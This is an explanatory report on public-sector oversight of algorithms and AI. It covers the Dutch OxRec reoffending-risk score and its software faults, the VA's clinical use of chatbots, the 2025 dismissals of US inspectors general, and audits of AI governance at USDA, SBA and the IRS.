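| | Any new crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
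| Average error when the risk was too low | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average error when the risk was too high | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

From this, the inspectorate estimated that a correct OxRec calculation would have given a different category for general reoffending in about 21 per cent of cases, usually a higher one. If that share applied to 44,000 uses a year, about 9,200 would have had the wrong category, roughly 6,300 too low and 2,900 too high.

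That calculation is unreliable because the inspectorate counted combinations of answers, not people. A rare combination, such as a married woman with a high income and a long sentence for violence, counted as much as the most common one. Listing every combination also gives "yes" and "no" equal weight, so about half of the imaginary people presumably had a severe mental illness. OxRec's developer Seena Fazel says the real share in comparable groups is at most 3 per cent. The inspectorate's figure for scores that were too low is therefore probably much higher than it would be among real people.

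Even the claim that the right category would usually have been higher is uncertain. Three of the four lengths of imprisonment on the form are six months or more, and the swap made scores too low for people in those groups. But probation officers also assess suspects and offenders who are not in prison, and the swap made their scores too high. If they make up most real cases, the faults may have raised more scores than they lowered.

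The software faults alone do not explain the 21 per cent, which also includes the effect of leaving out migration background and severe mental illness. The inspectorate's benchmark formula included migration background, which the probation service had good legal reasons to exclude.

Some of the press misread the figure. DutchNews.nl reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time", which sounds as if 20% of its predictions about who would reoffend were wrong. The inspectorate did not compare predictions with later crimes. Recalculating scores can show that software departs from its formula, but not whether the formula predicts reoffending well.

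The inspectorate could have got a better estimate by recalculating real cases. It pointed out that the service could have retrained OxRec on the data it had collected since 2018. The same data could have shown how many people the software faults moved into another category, but not the effect of the two missing facts.

### An average of one point

Fazel thought the inspectorate's account was exaggerated. In an email quoted in NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), he wrote that his team had simulated 100,000 people and found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1 per cent, presumably one percentage point. He also pointed out that OxRec's original developers had not helped program the Dutch software. He rejected the claim that OxRec relied on old Swedish data because his team had adapted it for the Netherlands,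 although the team had done so only by scaling the results.

Both estimates could be right. Suppose 1,000 people have correct risks spread evenly between 10 and 60 per cent, with 20 people for each percentage point. A fault lowers half of the risks by 6 points and raises the other half by 4. The average risk falls by only one point. But 60 people drop from high to medium, 60 drop from medium to low, 40 rise from low to medium and 40 rise from medium to high, so 200 of the 1,000 people are in the wrong category.

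The result is very different if the one point is the average size of the error, with overestimates and underestimates not cancelling out. If the fault lowers everyone's risk by exactly one point, only 40 people change category. In the remarks NL Times quoted, Fazel did not say which kind of average he had used, how his group of 100,000 people was composed, or whether he meant violent crime or any crime. This matters because the inspectorate's own average errors for violent crime were also about one point.

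Neither measure is enough to judge the harm. An average can hide large errors, and the inspectorate found some of more than 15 points. A count of category changes gives the same weight to a fall from 31 to 29 per cent as to one from 45 to 29. The most useful figure would be the number of real people whose estimated risk was wrong by, say, five points or more.

### The unknown effect on sentences

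The inspectorate did not study whether the wrong scores changed officers' advice, or how prosecutors and judges used that advice. In 2023 and 2024, officers' final judgement matched OxRec's category 78 per cent of the time, but they were looking at many of the same facts and might have reached the same view without OxRec.

Better evidence suggests that OxRec had some influence. Some officers told the inspectorate that they gave it as much weight as their own assessment and that it could settle doubtful cases. Staff heard in a training podcast that their judgement without OxRec was as reliable as tossing a coin. An earlier study by the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found that OxRec and a person's criminal record had the most influence on officers' final judgement, though OxRec was not decisive. For violent reoffending, OxRec had more influence than any other factor.

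A.C.L. Rutte, then state secretary for justice, told Parliament that it was impossible to find out afterwards whether officers would have given different advice, because nobody can reconstruct a human judgement. That is true of a single case, but researchers could compare people with very similar correct risks whom the faults had put in different categories. If officers recommended stricter conditions for those in the higher category, the label probably influenced their advice.

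In February 2026 an MP asked whether there were any known cases of an algorithm's estimate leading to an unjustly heavy punishment. Rutte's successor, Van Bruggen, answered no the following month, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (2026). His answer is weak reassurance because it relied on Rutte's letter, which had explained why the effect could not be established.

### Seven years without a check

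The researchers tested OxRec on Dutch data before the probation service began using the formula, so their test could not have revealed the software faults, and the service never repeated it. No person or committee was responsible for the algorithm, and the few people who understood it were spread across the three organisations. The inspectorate also found that the service did not test its software well enough to catch the errors.

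Officers were unlikely to notice the error themselves, because they often do not learn whether the people they assess reoffend, and a risk of 34 per cent looks as plausible as one of 39. The service was fairly open about OxRec, since the formula was public and every report included the result. Working through a handful of cases by hand would probably have exposed the swap, but apparently nobody did.

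The service also missed a chance to look more closely when Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, warned in 2020 that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling because people with a migration background are concentrated in some areas. The service replied that OxRec did not ask about ethnicity, and the minister told Parliament that the neighbourhood score reflected social and economic status. Neither explained why it could not also stand in for ethnicity. Over the next five years, the service took no steps to measure or prevent discrimination.

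Van Dijck's warning concerned a different problem from the swapped formulas, but investigating it properly would have meant running OxRec with and without the neighbourhood score. Someone doing that might have noticed that the software and the published formula gave different results.

The inspectorate concluded that the service was prohibited from using either income or the neighbourhood score because it had not met the strict conditions set by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. One condition is that such factors must substantially improve the predictions. The service defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it changed the result by only 0 to 2 per cent on average, but such a small effect is also a good reason to remove it. The case for removing income is less clear because nobody has tested OxRec without it. Van Bruggen accepted that ignoring factors linked to reoffending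 could make the estimates less realistic, and said the service would remove a factor only if it discriminated without justification.

### An inspectorate inside the ministry

This was the inspectorate's first study of an algorithm. It is part of the Ministry of Justice and Security, which is also responsible for probation policy, so the inspectorate is closer to the people it examines than the Court of Audit is. A minister might dislike findings about a system the ministry had defended in Parliament.

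The inspectorate showed little sign of deference. It concluded that OxRec failed nearly every standard for government algorithms, and it criticised the minister's 2020 answer along with the probation service's. It also had access to the source code, which many outside auditors would struggle to get.

The inspectorate's advice about stopping OxRec was much softer. It said it was "logical" to repair the faults as soon as possible, and to suspend OxRec if a quick repair was impossible, but it did not include this among its five numbered recommendations. It also noted that the probation service expected serious operational problems, which the inspectorate had not studied itself. The softer wording may reflect that gap in its evidence as much as its place in the ministry.

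### The pause and the promised update

The inspectorate warned the probation service's directors about OxRec in July 2025. The service paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, officers would have used it about 25,000 times in those seven months, some of them after the service had corrected the swap.

Rutte attributed the delay to the need to prepare new working methods for many staff. The service agreed the pause with prosecutors, the courts and the prison service, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a memo from officials to the state secretary. Officers now assess the risk of reoffending without OxRec, and colleagues check their work. The service intends to resume using OxRec after making all the improvements.

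The inspectorate asked the service to report every six months on how it was carrying out the recommendations. In response, the ministry said only that the state secretary expected to inform Parliament in autumn 2026. Van Bruggen repeated this in March and added that the update would cover any effects on public safety. The inspectorate will again give special attention to digital technology and vulnerable people in 2027, according to plans the government sent Parliament on 28 September (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026).

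### Does OxRec count as AI?

The European Union's AI law sets strict requirements for systems that assess whether someone will commit a crime. The probation service argued that OxRec is not AI because it does not keep learning while in use. This is a poor argument, because under the law an AI system "may" adapt after launch but does not have to, and most machine-learning systems do not adapt while in use.

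The inspectorate argued that OxRec is AI because a computer derived its weights from the records of Swedish prisoners. It concluded that most of the law's requirements would apply from August 2030, because OxRec was already in use. It did not count the three algorithms for sexual offences as AI, because people had devised their rules.

Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*, find it plausible that OxRec falls under the AI Act, but less certain than the inspectorate suggested. In a Cox model, people decide which facts to include and how they fit together, and the computer only calculates the weights. More complex systems can detect, without people specifying it, that young suspects with many convictions form a distinct group, for example. But computer scientists routinely describe some equally simple methods as machine learning. Bijlsma and colleagues are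 also unconvinced by the distinction between OxRec and the other three algorithms, which also rest on statistical research.

A broad definition could bring ordinary statistics in schools, banks and hospitals under the law, while a narrow one could exempt a score that affects people's freedom in a field the law lists as high-risk. The EU's Court of Justice will have to settle the question. The probation service did not need to wait for a ruling before checking OxRec, because data protection law already required it to assess the risks.

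If OxRec is AI, the role of probation officers also matters legally. The AI law bans systems that predict crime solely by profiling people, and the inspectorate considered OxRec exempt because an officer makes the final assessment. That exemption is harder to defend if the service teaches officers that their own judgement is no better than tossing a coin.

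## Chatbots in US veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides two chatbots that its staff may use with patients' health information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Both run on large language models, so they are closer to the products of frontier AI companies than any system in the earlier cases. They are also harder to check. OxRec has one correct result for each set of answers, so the Dutch inspectors could compare the software with a published formula. A chatbot can summarise the same medical appointment in many acceptable ways, but it can also leave out an allergy or add a made-up symptom.

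The department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) reviewed the clinical use of the chatbots in the department's health service, the Veterans Health Administration. The office published a short warning in January 2026 and the full review in June. The office found that staff were using the chatbots to draft medical notes without the safeguards for high-impact AI. The department had no formal way to track the chatbots' errors, and its AI leaders had not coordinated with its patient safety centre.

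### How the inspectors worked

Inspectors began work on VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) on 14 October 2025, lost 24 days to a government shutdown, and finished analysing their evidence on 5 February 2026. The four team members list qualifications in psychology, social work, law and medicine. They read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes, and interviewed leaders from the health service and the technology office. They also sorted prompts (instructions typed into a chatbot) that staff had shared with one another, and searched the database where hospitals report mistakes.

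They did not test the chatbots or compare AI-drafted notes with what patients had said. Their review is good evidence of how the department managed the chatbots, but it can't show how often the chatbots made mistakes or harmed anyone.

The inspectors cited error rates from a 2025 study by Elham Asgari and colleagues, who examined AI-written clinical notes. The researchers found hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact, at a rate of 1.5 per cent. They classed 44 per cent of these as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The AI also left out 3.5 per cent of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17 per cent of those omissions were major.

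Because a note has many sentences, even these low rates can lead to errors in many notes. If the hallucination rate is also per sentence, about 0.66 per cent of sentences contain a major hallucination. Assuming that errors are independent, a 30-sentence draft would then have roughly an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one. The figure for the department's chatbots could be much higher or lower, because the study did not test them and error rates depend partly on the prompt.

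### What staff used the chatbots for

Nobody knows how many clinicians use the chatbots for patient care, because the department has no way to measure it. Some news outlets put the number above 15,000. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) points out that this figure is not in the review and probably comes from adding the active users of two online discussion sites about AI, 10,997 and 4,835. Some people may have used both sites, and people who discuss chatbots don't necessarily use them for patient care.

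The shared prompts are better evidence. Two employees had created an app where colleagues could upload prompts for VA GPT and Copilot Chat, and the inspectors found 135 in it. They classed 79 (59 per cent) as clinical: 56 for drafting clinical notes, 17 for summarising patient care and 6 for other purposes. People who share prompts are probably keener than most, so this percentage can't be applied to all chatbot use. But the prompts show that drafting notes was a common idea among enthusiasts.

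The department also encouraged clinical use, although one of its AI leaders told the inspectors that the chatbots were "not purpose-built as clinical solutions". Its AI teams gave regular presentations on using generative AI in health care and shared instructions for using VA GPT to write clinical notes. The teams offered tips on prompts but did not check which prompts worked well.

Staff could use other chatbots, but not with patients' information. A VA staff guide listed Perplexity and OpenEvidence as "allowed" but not "approved", and described what people could use as "Whatever pops up and isn't blocked!" The inspectors did not examine those products.

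### Why the AI note-taker had more safeguards

In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to label a use of AI "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as health and safety. The office's examples include diagnosis and treatment. Agencies must test a high-impact system before launch, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards, among other safeguards.

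The department listed 367 uses of AI in its latest inventory and labelled 215 of them high-impact, Nextgov/FCW reported in *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). One of the 215 was the chatbot on its public website, according to Air Force Times. VA GPT and Copilot Chat did not get the label, but Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts the notes, did. Most of the shared clinical prompts were for similar work.

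| | Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Drafting notes of appointments | General office work, including clinical notes |
| Source of the draft | The conversation it hears | Text the clinician supplies |
| Availability during the review | Pilot | All staff |
| High-impact label | Yes | No |
| Testing before launch | Required | Not required |
| Monitoring for harm | Required | Not required |

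The department's AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for how they used them. VA OIG called the comparison flawed because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas a chatbot writes new text, such as an entry in a patient's record.

The department had a better argument, but it does not explain why chatbots were treated differently from the scribe, which produces the same kind of draft. After the January warning, an official told Nextgov/FCW that clinicians used AI only as a support tool and that staff always made the decisions about care. If so, a chatbot's draft might not be a "principal basis" for anything. But clinicians also make the decisions when they use the scribe, which the department still labelled high-impact.

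The most likely reason is that the scribe was obviously a medical tool when the department chose it, whereas people could use the chatbots for almost anything. The department's AI strategy, *Building the Future* (2025), called for it to "rapidly expand access" to general-purpose tools but to pilot scribes and extend them only if the pilots succeeded. The White House rules apply to uses of AI, so the department could have labelled the drafting of clinical notes high-impact without requiring clinical tests for tidying up emails, which would have been excessive. Its inventory had a category for uses presumed to be high-impact and then judged not to be, but the department listed none there.

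Political pressure also played a part. One AI leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", and the inspectors concluded that the emphasis on removing barriers had influenced decisions about oversight. The White House memo told agencies to remove needless bureaucracy, but it kept the safeguards for high-impact AI. When the memo came out, Charles Worthington, then the department's chief AI officer, told colleagues in an email published by the ACLU (2025) that it kept many of the old requirements and that the department should carry on as before but "go faster". The memo helps explain why the launch was fast, but it did not require the department to go without safeguards.

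The inspectors compared the two kinds of tool by their safeguards and not by their error rates, so the review does not establish that the scribe's notes are more accurate. *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* (Robles, 2026) reports that the department has since decided to expand the scribe gradually and was seeking a contract to cover the whole organisation.

### Mistakes that leave no trace

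Hospitals report medical errors and near misses to a database that the health service shares with the military's Defense Health Agency. The database receives about 180,000 reports a year. VA OIG searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

This is weak evidence that the chatbots are safe. Suppose a doctor pastes the transcript of an appointment into VA GPT, and the draft note leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy. The doctor signs it without noticing. A month later a colleague reads the note and prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a reaction. The hospital's safety manager records a medication error but doesn't mention AI, because neither the manager nor the colleague knows that a chatbot wrote the note.

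The database had no category for AI. In 2025, the National Center for Patient Safety, which oversees the health service's safety programmes, had asked the Defense Health Agency to add AI to the list of causes, but the request led to no formal decision. The centre's AI lead told the inspectors that it was "very tricky" to spot AI's role in an incident.

A new category would help only when someone already suspects that a chatbot was involved. In the penicillin example, the manager would also need a label on the note showing that it was written with AI. The department cannot identify records that staff wrote with AI. The inspectors recognised this as a serious gap, but they did not explicitly ask for labels in any of their three recommendations.

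The department's AI leaders might have noticed these problems sooner if they had consulted the patient safety centre before launching the chatbots. The centre's AI lead reported only one meeting about AI with the office that houses the National AI Institute, and said other attempts to make contact had not led to a joint group. The institute had three staff and worked informally with the chief AI officer's team, according to VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Hospitals and programme offices could develop or buy AI without formal approval from either team.

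The department could measure some errors without waiting for incident reports. It could run the 56 shared prompts for clinical notes on invented appointments and have doctors count the chatbots' errors and omissions. This would not require access to Microsoft's code, and staff could repeat the test whenever a chatbot changed. Copilot Chat changed before the full review came out. It had no web search when the inspectors studied it, but by June 2026 the health service had reported that the feature was on. Web search could give clinicians more current information, but it could also introduce errors that earlier tests would have missed.

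### The early warning

VA OIG published its warning on 15 January 2026, 36 days after the last interview it relied on, while the review was still under way. It cited the "critical nature of the issue" and wanted the health service's leaders to know about the risk. The health service had received a draft ten days before publication.

The office calls this kind of document a preliminary result advisory memorandum. This one made no recommendations, and the office followed its usual inspection standards except the one on reporting. The office has used the same format for other urgent problems. For example, VA OIG's *Concerns Around Acute Ischemic Stroke Practice* described delays in diagnosing and treating patients with stroke symptoms at a hospital in South Carolina.

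The chatbot memo was more speculative. Task & Purpose noted that it was only two pages long and gave no specific cases in which the chatbots had put patients at risk. The lack of cases would be a fair criticism of most safety warnings, but it is weaker here because the department had no system that would have recorded them. The warning was also a modest step, since it did not restrict anyone's use of the chatbots.

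The warning brought results fairly quickly. The department's AI leaders gave the patient safety centre a place on the subcommittee that assesses AI, and the centre planned with the Defense Health Agency to add an AI category to the database. The centre had already failed to get that category on its own, which is good evidence that the inspectors made a difference. The inspectors published the full review 147 days after the warning. Most of that time came after they had finished analysing the evidence, so waiting for the final report would have delayed the warning by months without adding much.

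### Fixes due in April 2027

John Bartrum, then head of the health service, replied to the draft review on 19 May 2026. He accepted the second and third recommendations in full and the first "in principle". The deadline for all three is April 2027, 15 months after the warning.

| Recommendation | The department's plan | Progress by the June review |
|---|---|---|
| Define which clinical uses are permissible and who oversees them | Guidance on clinical use, with technical controls and penalties for misuse | A working group on AI in health care, announced in January |
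| Consider adapting the scribe's safeguards for the chatbots | Guidance requiring tests before use, impact assessments and monitoring | None reported beyond the working group |
| Include AI in patient safety programmes and train staff to report problems | Updated reporting systems and educational material | Safety centre on the AI subcommittee; its advice added to material for future launches |

The second plan goes further than the inspectors asked. They wanted the department to consider whether the scribe's safeguards should apply, and the department promised guidance to ensure similar checks when clinicians use general-purpose tools. It did not promise to label the chatbots high-impact or to restrict clinical use until the guidance is ready, though the inspectors had not asked it to suspend that use.

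The penalties could undermine the third plan, because a nurse who expects to be punished for misusing a chatbot might not mention it when reporting a mistake. The Joint Commission, which accredits the department's hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommend voluntary, blinded reporting of AI incidents. The department could adopt that approach and reserve penalties for serious misuse.

VA OIG's web page for the review lists all three recommendations as open, which is unsurprising given the 2027 deadline. The larger worry is turnover in leadership. Bartrum resigned that summer, according to FedScoop's *VA health secretary quits less than a year into tenure*. The department's chief technology and AI officer had announced his departure in March, as Bureaucracy Times reported. The working group and the subcommittee remain responsible for most of the plan, so it can continue without either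 man, but new leaders may care less about promises they did not make.

### The inspectors' own use of Copilot Chat

While reviewing Copilot Chat, the inspectors also used it to examine interview transcripts, documents and questionnaire answers, according to an appendix to the full review. The prompts were standardised, evaluated and reviewed by colleagues. The inspectors then checked the output against the original material, edited the report and took full responsibility for it.

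The VA Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) was using AI to transcribe and summarise interviews in 2025, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategies* (2025). Graham (2026) reported in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* that the office also uses Copilot Chat in its hospital inspections. VA OIG's *Compliance Plan for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) requires employees to seek approval for each new use of AI. A subcommittee that includes specialists in technology, law and privacy considers each request and can later withdraw its approval.

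The office says its own use of Copilot Chat is not high-impact because inspectors do not rely on AI as the principal basis for decisions. The department could make the same argument about a doctor who carefully checks a draft note. The office has a stronger case, because it evaluates its prompts and the department does not, and because a mistake in a draft report is less dangerous than one in a patient's record. Still, the office has an interest in how broadly people interpret "high-impact", since a broad interpretation could create more work for its inspectors.

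The main safeguard, checking each statement in a summary against the transcript, should reveal anything that Copilot Chat invented or distorted, but not necessarily what it left out. In the study the inspectors cited, the omission rate was more than twice the hallucination rate. The inspectors could catch omissions by also reading the full transcripts, but the appendix does not specify whether they did.

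None of this gives the department or Microsoft control over the findings, and the inspectors criticised how the department managed Copilot Chat even though they used it themselves. Confidentiality is a more practical concern. The review's footnotes point to inspection files at the department's address on SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, so the office and the department appear to share some Microsoft systems. The office should be able to show that department officials cannot read what inspectors enter into Copilot Chat, particularly when an employee has complained about a manager. The President's power to dismiss the inspector general is a much greater threat to the office's independence than a shared chatbot. He used that power in January 2025 against the predecessor of Cheryl Mason, the current inspector general.

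## The 2025 dismissals and what US inspectors general have since found about AI

On the night of 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". He dismissed those at most of the largest departments, including Defense, State, Agriculture and Veterans Affairs, but not those at Justice and Homeland Security. Several of those dismissed were his own first-term appointees.

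Since the 2025 dismissals, inspectors general have published critical reports on how agencies manage AI. Most of the reports cover an agency's whole inventory of AI systems, from risk scores for tax returns to chatbots. They concentrate on records and procedures rather than tests of the models. They also give some evidence on whether the dismissals made the offices more timid.

### A notice that never came

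Trump had also removed inspectors general in 2020, telling Congress little more than that he had lost confidence in them. Congress amended the law in 2022 to require that the 30 days' notice include detailed reasons specific to the person. According to the Congressional Research Service, the amendments also allow only certain officials from the inspector general community to fill a vacancy temporarily, and require the President to report to Congress if a vacant post goes a long time without a nominee.

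In January 2025 Congress received neither the notice nor the individual reasons. Hannibal Ware, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, replied to the White House the same night, saying the emails were not legally sufficient. He and seven others sued in February, including Phyllis Fong, who had been the Agriculture Department's inspector general since 2002.

That September, Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the President had broken the law. She did not reinstate the eight, because he could have sent Congress a proper notice and removed them again 30 days later. The ruling shows how little protection the notice rule offers. The rule gives Congress a month to object and requires the President to put his reasons in writing, but it does not limit what those reasons may be. If a court also provides no remedy for a breach, a president faces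 few consequences for ignoring the rule.

The limit applied only to temporary heads, and the President nominated political allies to the permanent posts, which need the Senate's consent. Cheryl Mason, the new inspector general for Veterans Affairs, had advised the department's secretary. He chose Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, for the Labor Department. William Kirk now holds Ware's old post and promised "independent, objective, and timely oversight" in SBA OIG's *Spring 2026 Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026).

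The administration also pressured the inspectors' joint council, which coordinates their work, investigates complaints against them and runs the website where many of them publish. In autumn 2025 the White House budget office withheld the council's money, and the site went offline at the start of October. A budget office spokesman accused inspectors general of corruption and partisanship. The office released part of the money in November, after two senior Republican senators objected. The site was working again in 2026, and the tax inspector general published a report on AI there that September.

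### The arguments over control

The administration's case rests on the Constitution, which gives executive power to the President. Inspectors general use some of that power when they issue subpoenas and, in some offices since 2002, make arrests. Voters can remove a president who uses these powers badly, but not an inspector general. Government lawyers argued in the lawsuit that Congress therefore may not force the President to keep an official he distrusts, even for 30 days. Ronald Reagan also set a precedent in 1981 when he dismissed all the inspectors general he had inherited, though he reappointed some of them after Congress protested. Someone like Fong, who served under four presidents with no fixed term, could also become hard to hold to account.

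The case for independence starts with the conflict of interest that led Congress to create these offices. An inspector general who can be fired overnight has a reason to avoid subjects that would anger the President, even without an order to do so. Candid audits also help voters learn what agencies are doing, which they need to know to judge a president.

The constitutional argument supports the President's power to choose inspectors general more strongly than it supports the way he dismissed these. To follow the law, he would have had to wait a month and explain the dismissals in writing. He could still have replaced all 17, and Congress could have checked whether any of them was investigating something embarrassing.

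### Agriculture's 82 uses of AI

USDA's Office of Inspector General began work on the department's AI in July 2025, six months after Fong's dismissal, and finished in March 2026. Its report, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, published in May 2026, covers all 82 uses that the department listed as operating in its 2024 inventory. The inspectors had to use that inventory because the department did not publish the next one until January 2026.

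The department's rules require a senior official to authorise every computer system before it starts operating. The official reviews the security checks, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and takes responsibility for it. The inspectors found that 73 of the 82 uses had started without this authorisation, and that two of the other nine lacked some of the required documents.

These figures count missing decisions and records, not security breaches. The inspectors did not try to break into any of the systems, and they reported no data leaks. Some of the 73 may have been checked through FedRAMP, the government's central security programme for cloud services, which the department mentioned in its reply as one possible source of a risk assessment. The inspectors did not count how many had been. But without its own authorisation, the department had no official who had accepted responsibility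 for the risk.

The inspectors also picked eight uses whose descriptions suggested that they were high-impact AI, and asked how the department had decided whether they were. The department had not carried out or recorded the reviews. This suggests that it was missing the cases that mattered most, but because the inspectors chose the likeliest candidates, the result does not show what proportion of all 82 uses are high-impact.

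Nobody could confirm the total of 82, either. The department compiled its inventory by asking staff once a year to report the AI they used. The inspectors worried about "shadow AI", tools that employees use without approval and would be unlikely to report.

USDA OIG faulted the department for putting AI adoption ahead of security and governance, even though rapid adoption is White House policy. However, the report's introduction repeats much of the White House's language about American dominance in AI.

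The department agreed with all four recommendations:

| What the inspectors asked for | What the department promised | Deadline in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A process to keep the inventory up to date | A checklist for all IT purchases, reviewed by the chief AI officer or a delegate | 30 June |
| Proper assessments of which uses are high-impact | A standard assessment form and a rule requiring staff to use it | 30 September |
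| Policies updated to cover AI | A review of existing policies, with changes where needed | 31 December |
| Risk assessment and authorisation before AI goes on the network | A process for reviewing new and existing systems that include AI | 31 December |

The purchasing checklist is a weak safeguard against shadow AI. It could catch a new chatbot contract, but not an employee who pastes farm records into a free chatbot. The inspectors still agreed that the department could fulfill this recommendation by giving its own finance office a copy of the checklist, and they did not require a new check of whether the inventory was complete.

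### A fraud pilot missing from the inventory

The Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small companies, had used machine learning since at least 2021 to look for fraud in pandemic loans, FedScoop reported. It published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. The agency published its first inventory in March 2026, listing seven uses, all at an early stage. In May, GAO recommended that it set up procedures to meet the reporting rules.

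The agency's inspector general followed with an advisory on 28 September. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency had not convened its AI governance board or finished the board's charter. It also had no final AI strategy, no policy on generative AI and no process for identifying high-impact uses. Managers said they had spent the past year improving computer infrastructure so they could adopt more advanced tools later.

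The agency had left its pilot for finding fraud in pandemic loans out of the inventory. The inspectors believed the pilot was high-impact, but managers said it was not, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. Bracken also points to a $300,000 contract that the agency signed in January with Palantir, a data analysis company, for a fraud prevention pilot. The agency announced in July that it was expanding its work with Palantir to identify fraud and help prosecute it.

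Managers could argue that a flag only starts an enquiry and that people make the decisions, much as the veterans' department argued about its chatbots. That argument is stronger if staff examine each flagged loan afresh and drop the weak cases, because the model may then not be the main basis for any serious decision. But if a flag is enough to put a shop owner under criminal investigation, the model probably is the main basis for that decision. An impact assessment could settle the question, but the agency has to do one only if it accepts the high-impact label.

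The agency agreed with all six of the inspector general's recommendations, which include recording every use of AI in its inventory at least once a year. As Bracken describes them, none of the six requires the agency to label this pilot high-impact, so it could adopt a new process for identifying high-impact uses and reach the same conclusion about the pilot.

### Two watchdogs at the tax agency

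The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) offers the best comparison between an inspector general and GAO, whose head the President cannot dismiss. The agency's inspector general, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), has reviewed its AI, and so has GAO, after two Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked it to.

GAO's audit ran from April 2024 to March 2026, so it covered the dismissals and large staff cuts at the IRS. The IRS's internal inventory of AI uses grew from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. Some help choose tax returns for audit, and others answer taxpayers' questions or translate old computer code. In most of the fraud and compliance uses, an official decides what to do with the model's result. But GAO found one system that automatically pauses a refund when it detects signs of possible identity theft, and an employee reviews the case afterwards.

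The auditors checked the entries for missing fields and inconsistent dates, compared them with technical documents, and interviewed the people responsible. They found faults in 62 entries. More than a quarter of all entries did not state what benefit the IRS expected, and nearly 10 per cent did not state whether the system was active or what stage it had reached. A tool for spotting possible insider threats entered the inventory in June 2025, although work on it had begun in November 2022.

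Other systems were missing altogether. Criminal investigators had not reported several AI tools they used to gather information online. The IRS had also left out the AI that ID.me, a contractor, used to verify taxpayers' identities. Officials told GAO they had not known ID.me was using AI. The agency needed to ask its contractors what their products did before staff could report such systems. It had not examined thousands of contract documents for signs of AI.

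The public saw even less of the IRS's AI use. Of the 126 uses the IRS had in June 2025, it classed 65 as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research. Only 25 of the remaining 61 appeared individually in the Treasury's public inventory in January 2026, which is about a fifth of all 126. The IRS told GAO that the people in charge of some systems, or the Treasury itself, had asked to keep those systems off the list.

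Staff losses made the inventory worse. The team that maintained it lost more than three-quarters of its staff and contractors in early 2025 and stopped checking the quality of entries. The research unit lost 63 people who worked on AI. Across the agency, about 40 per cent of IT staff and 80 per cent of executives left in 2025, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026).

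The cuts could affect the models as well as the paperwork. The IRS retrains its audit-selection models on the results of past audits. Fewer auditors produce fewer results, and officials told GAO that they might not have enough data to update the models when tax law changes. The models could then become less accurate after the staff who might have noticed had left.

TIGTA published its own report on 28 September 2026. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that inspectors interviewed managers and data scientists and looked for records of how staff had checked the data behind high-impact models. Only one of five cases had documents describing the tests.

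Five cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is, and missing records do not prove that the data were bad. Managers said they had checked the data but had not made written procedures a priority. Some of those checks may have been thorough, but nobody else can repeat a check that only the employee who did it remembers, and the IRS had just lost many such employees.

The IRS agreed to standardise and document the checks, and told TIGTA that it had already done so. It also promised to complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems in use. Its target was November 2026, seven months after the White House deadline for putting safeguards in place. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) adds that the agency was using AI for hundreds of purposes and had not yet assessed the risks of some.

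### What the IRS has and hasn't fixed

Both watchdogs had made recommendations about AI at the IRS before. The table shows the latest status they have published for each report, though some of these statuses are several months old.

| Watchdog and subject | Recommendations | Latest published status |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2023: choosing large partnerships to audit | 4 | At least one implemented |
| GAO, 2024: estimating unpaid tax and sampling returns with AI | 6 | Three implemented, two partly addressed, one open (April 2026) |
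| TIGTA, late 2024: AI governance | 2 | Both open (November 2025) |
| GAO, 2025: verifying identities | 1 of 4 concerned AI | The IRS had begun adding ID.me's AI to its inventory |
| GAO, March 2026: inventory, skills and management | 8 | All open (April 2026) |

GAO reported that, as of December 2025, the IRS had implemented only two of 16 recommendations from three earlier reports. GAO has since closed at least four of the 16, including three of the six in *Tax Gap* (2024). The IRS agreed with all eight recommendations from March 2026, and GAO did not expect the first formal update until the autumn, so the open recommendations from that month are not evidence of resistance.

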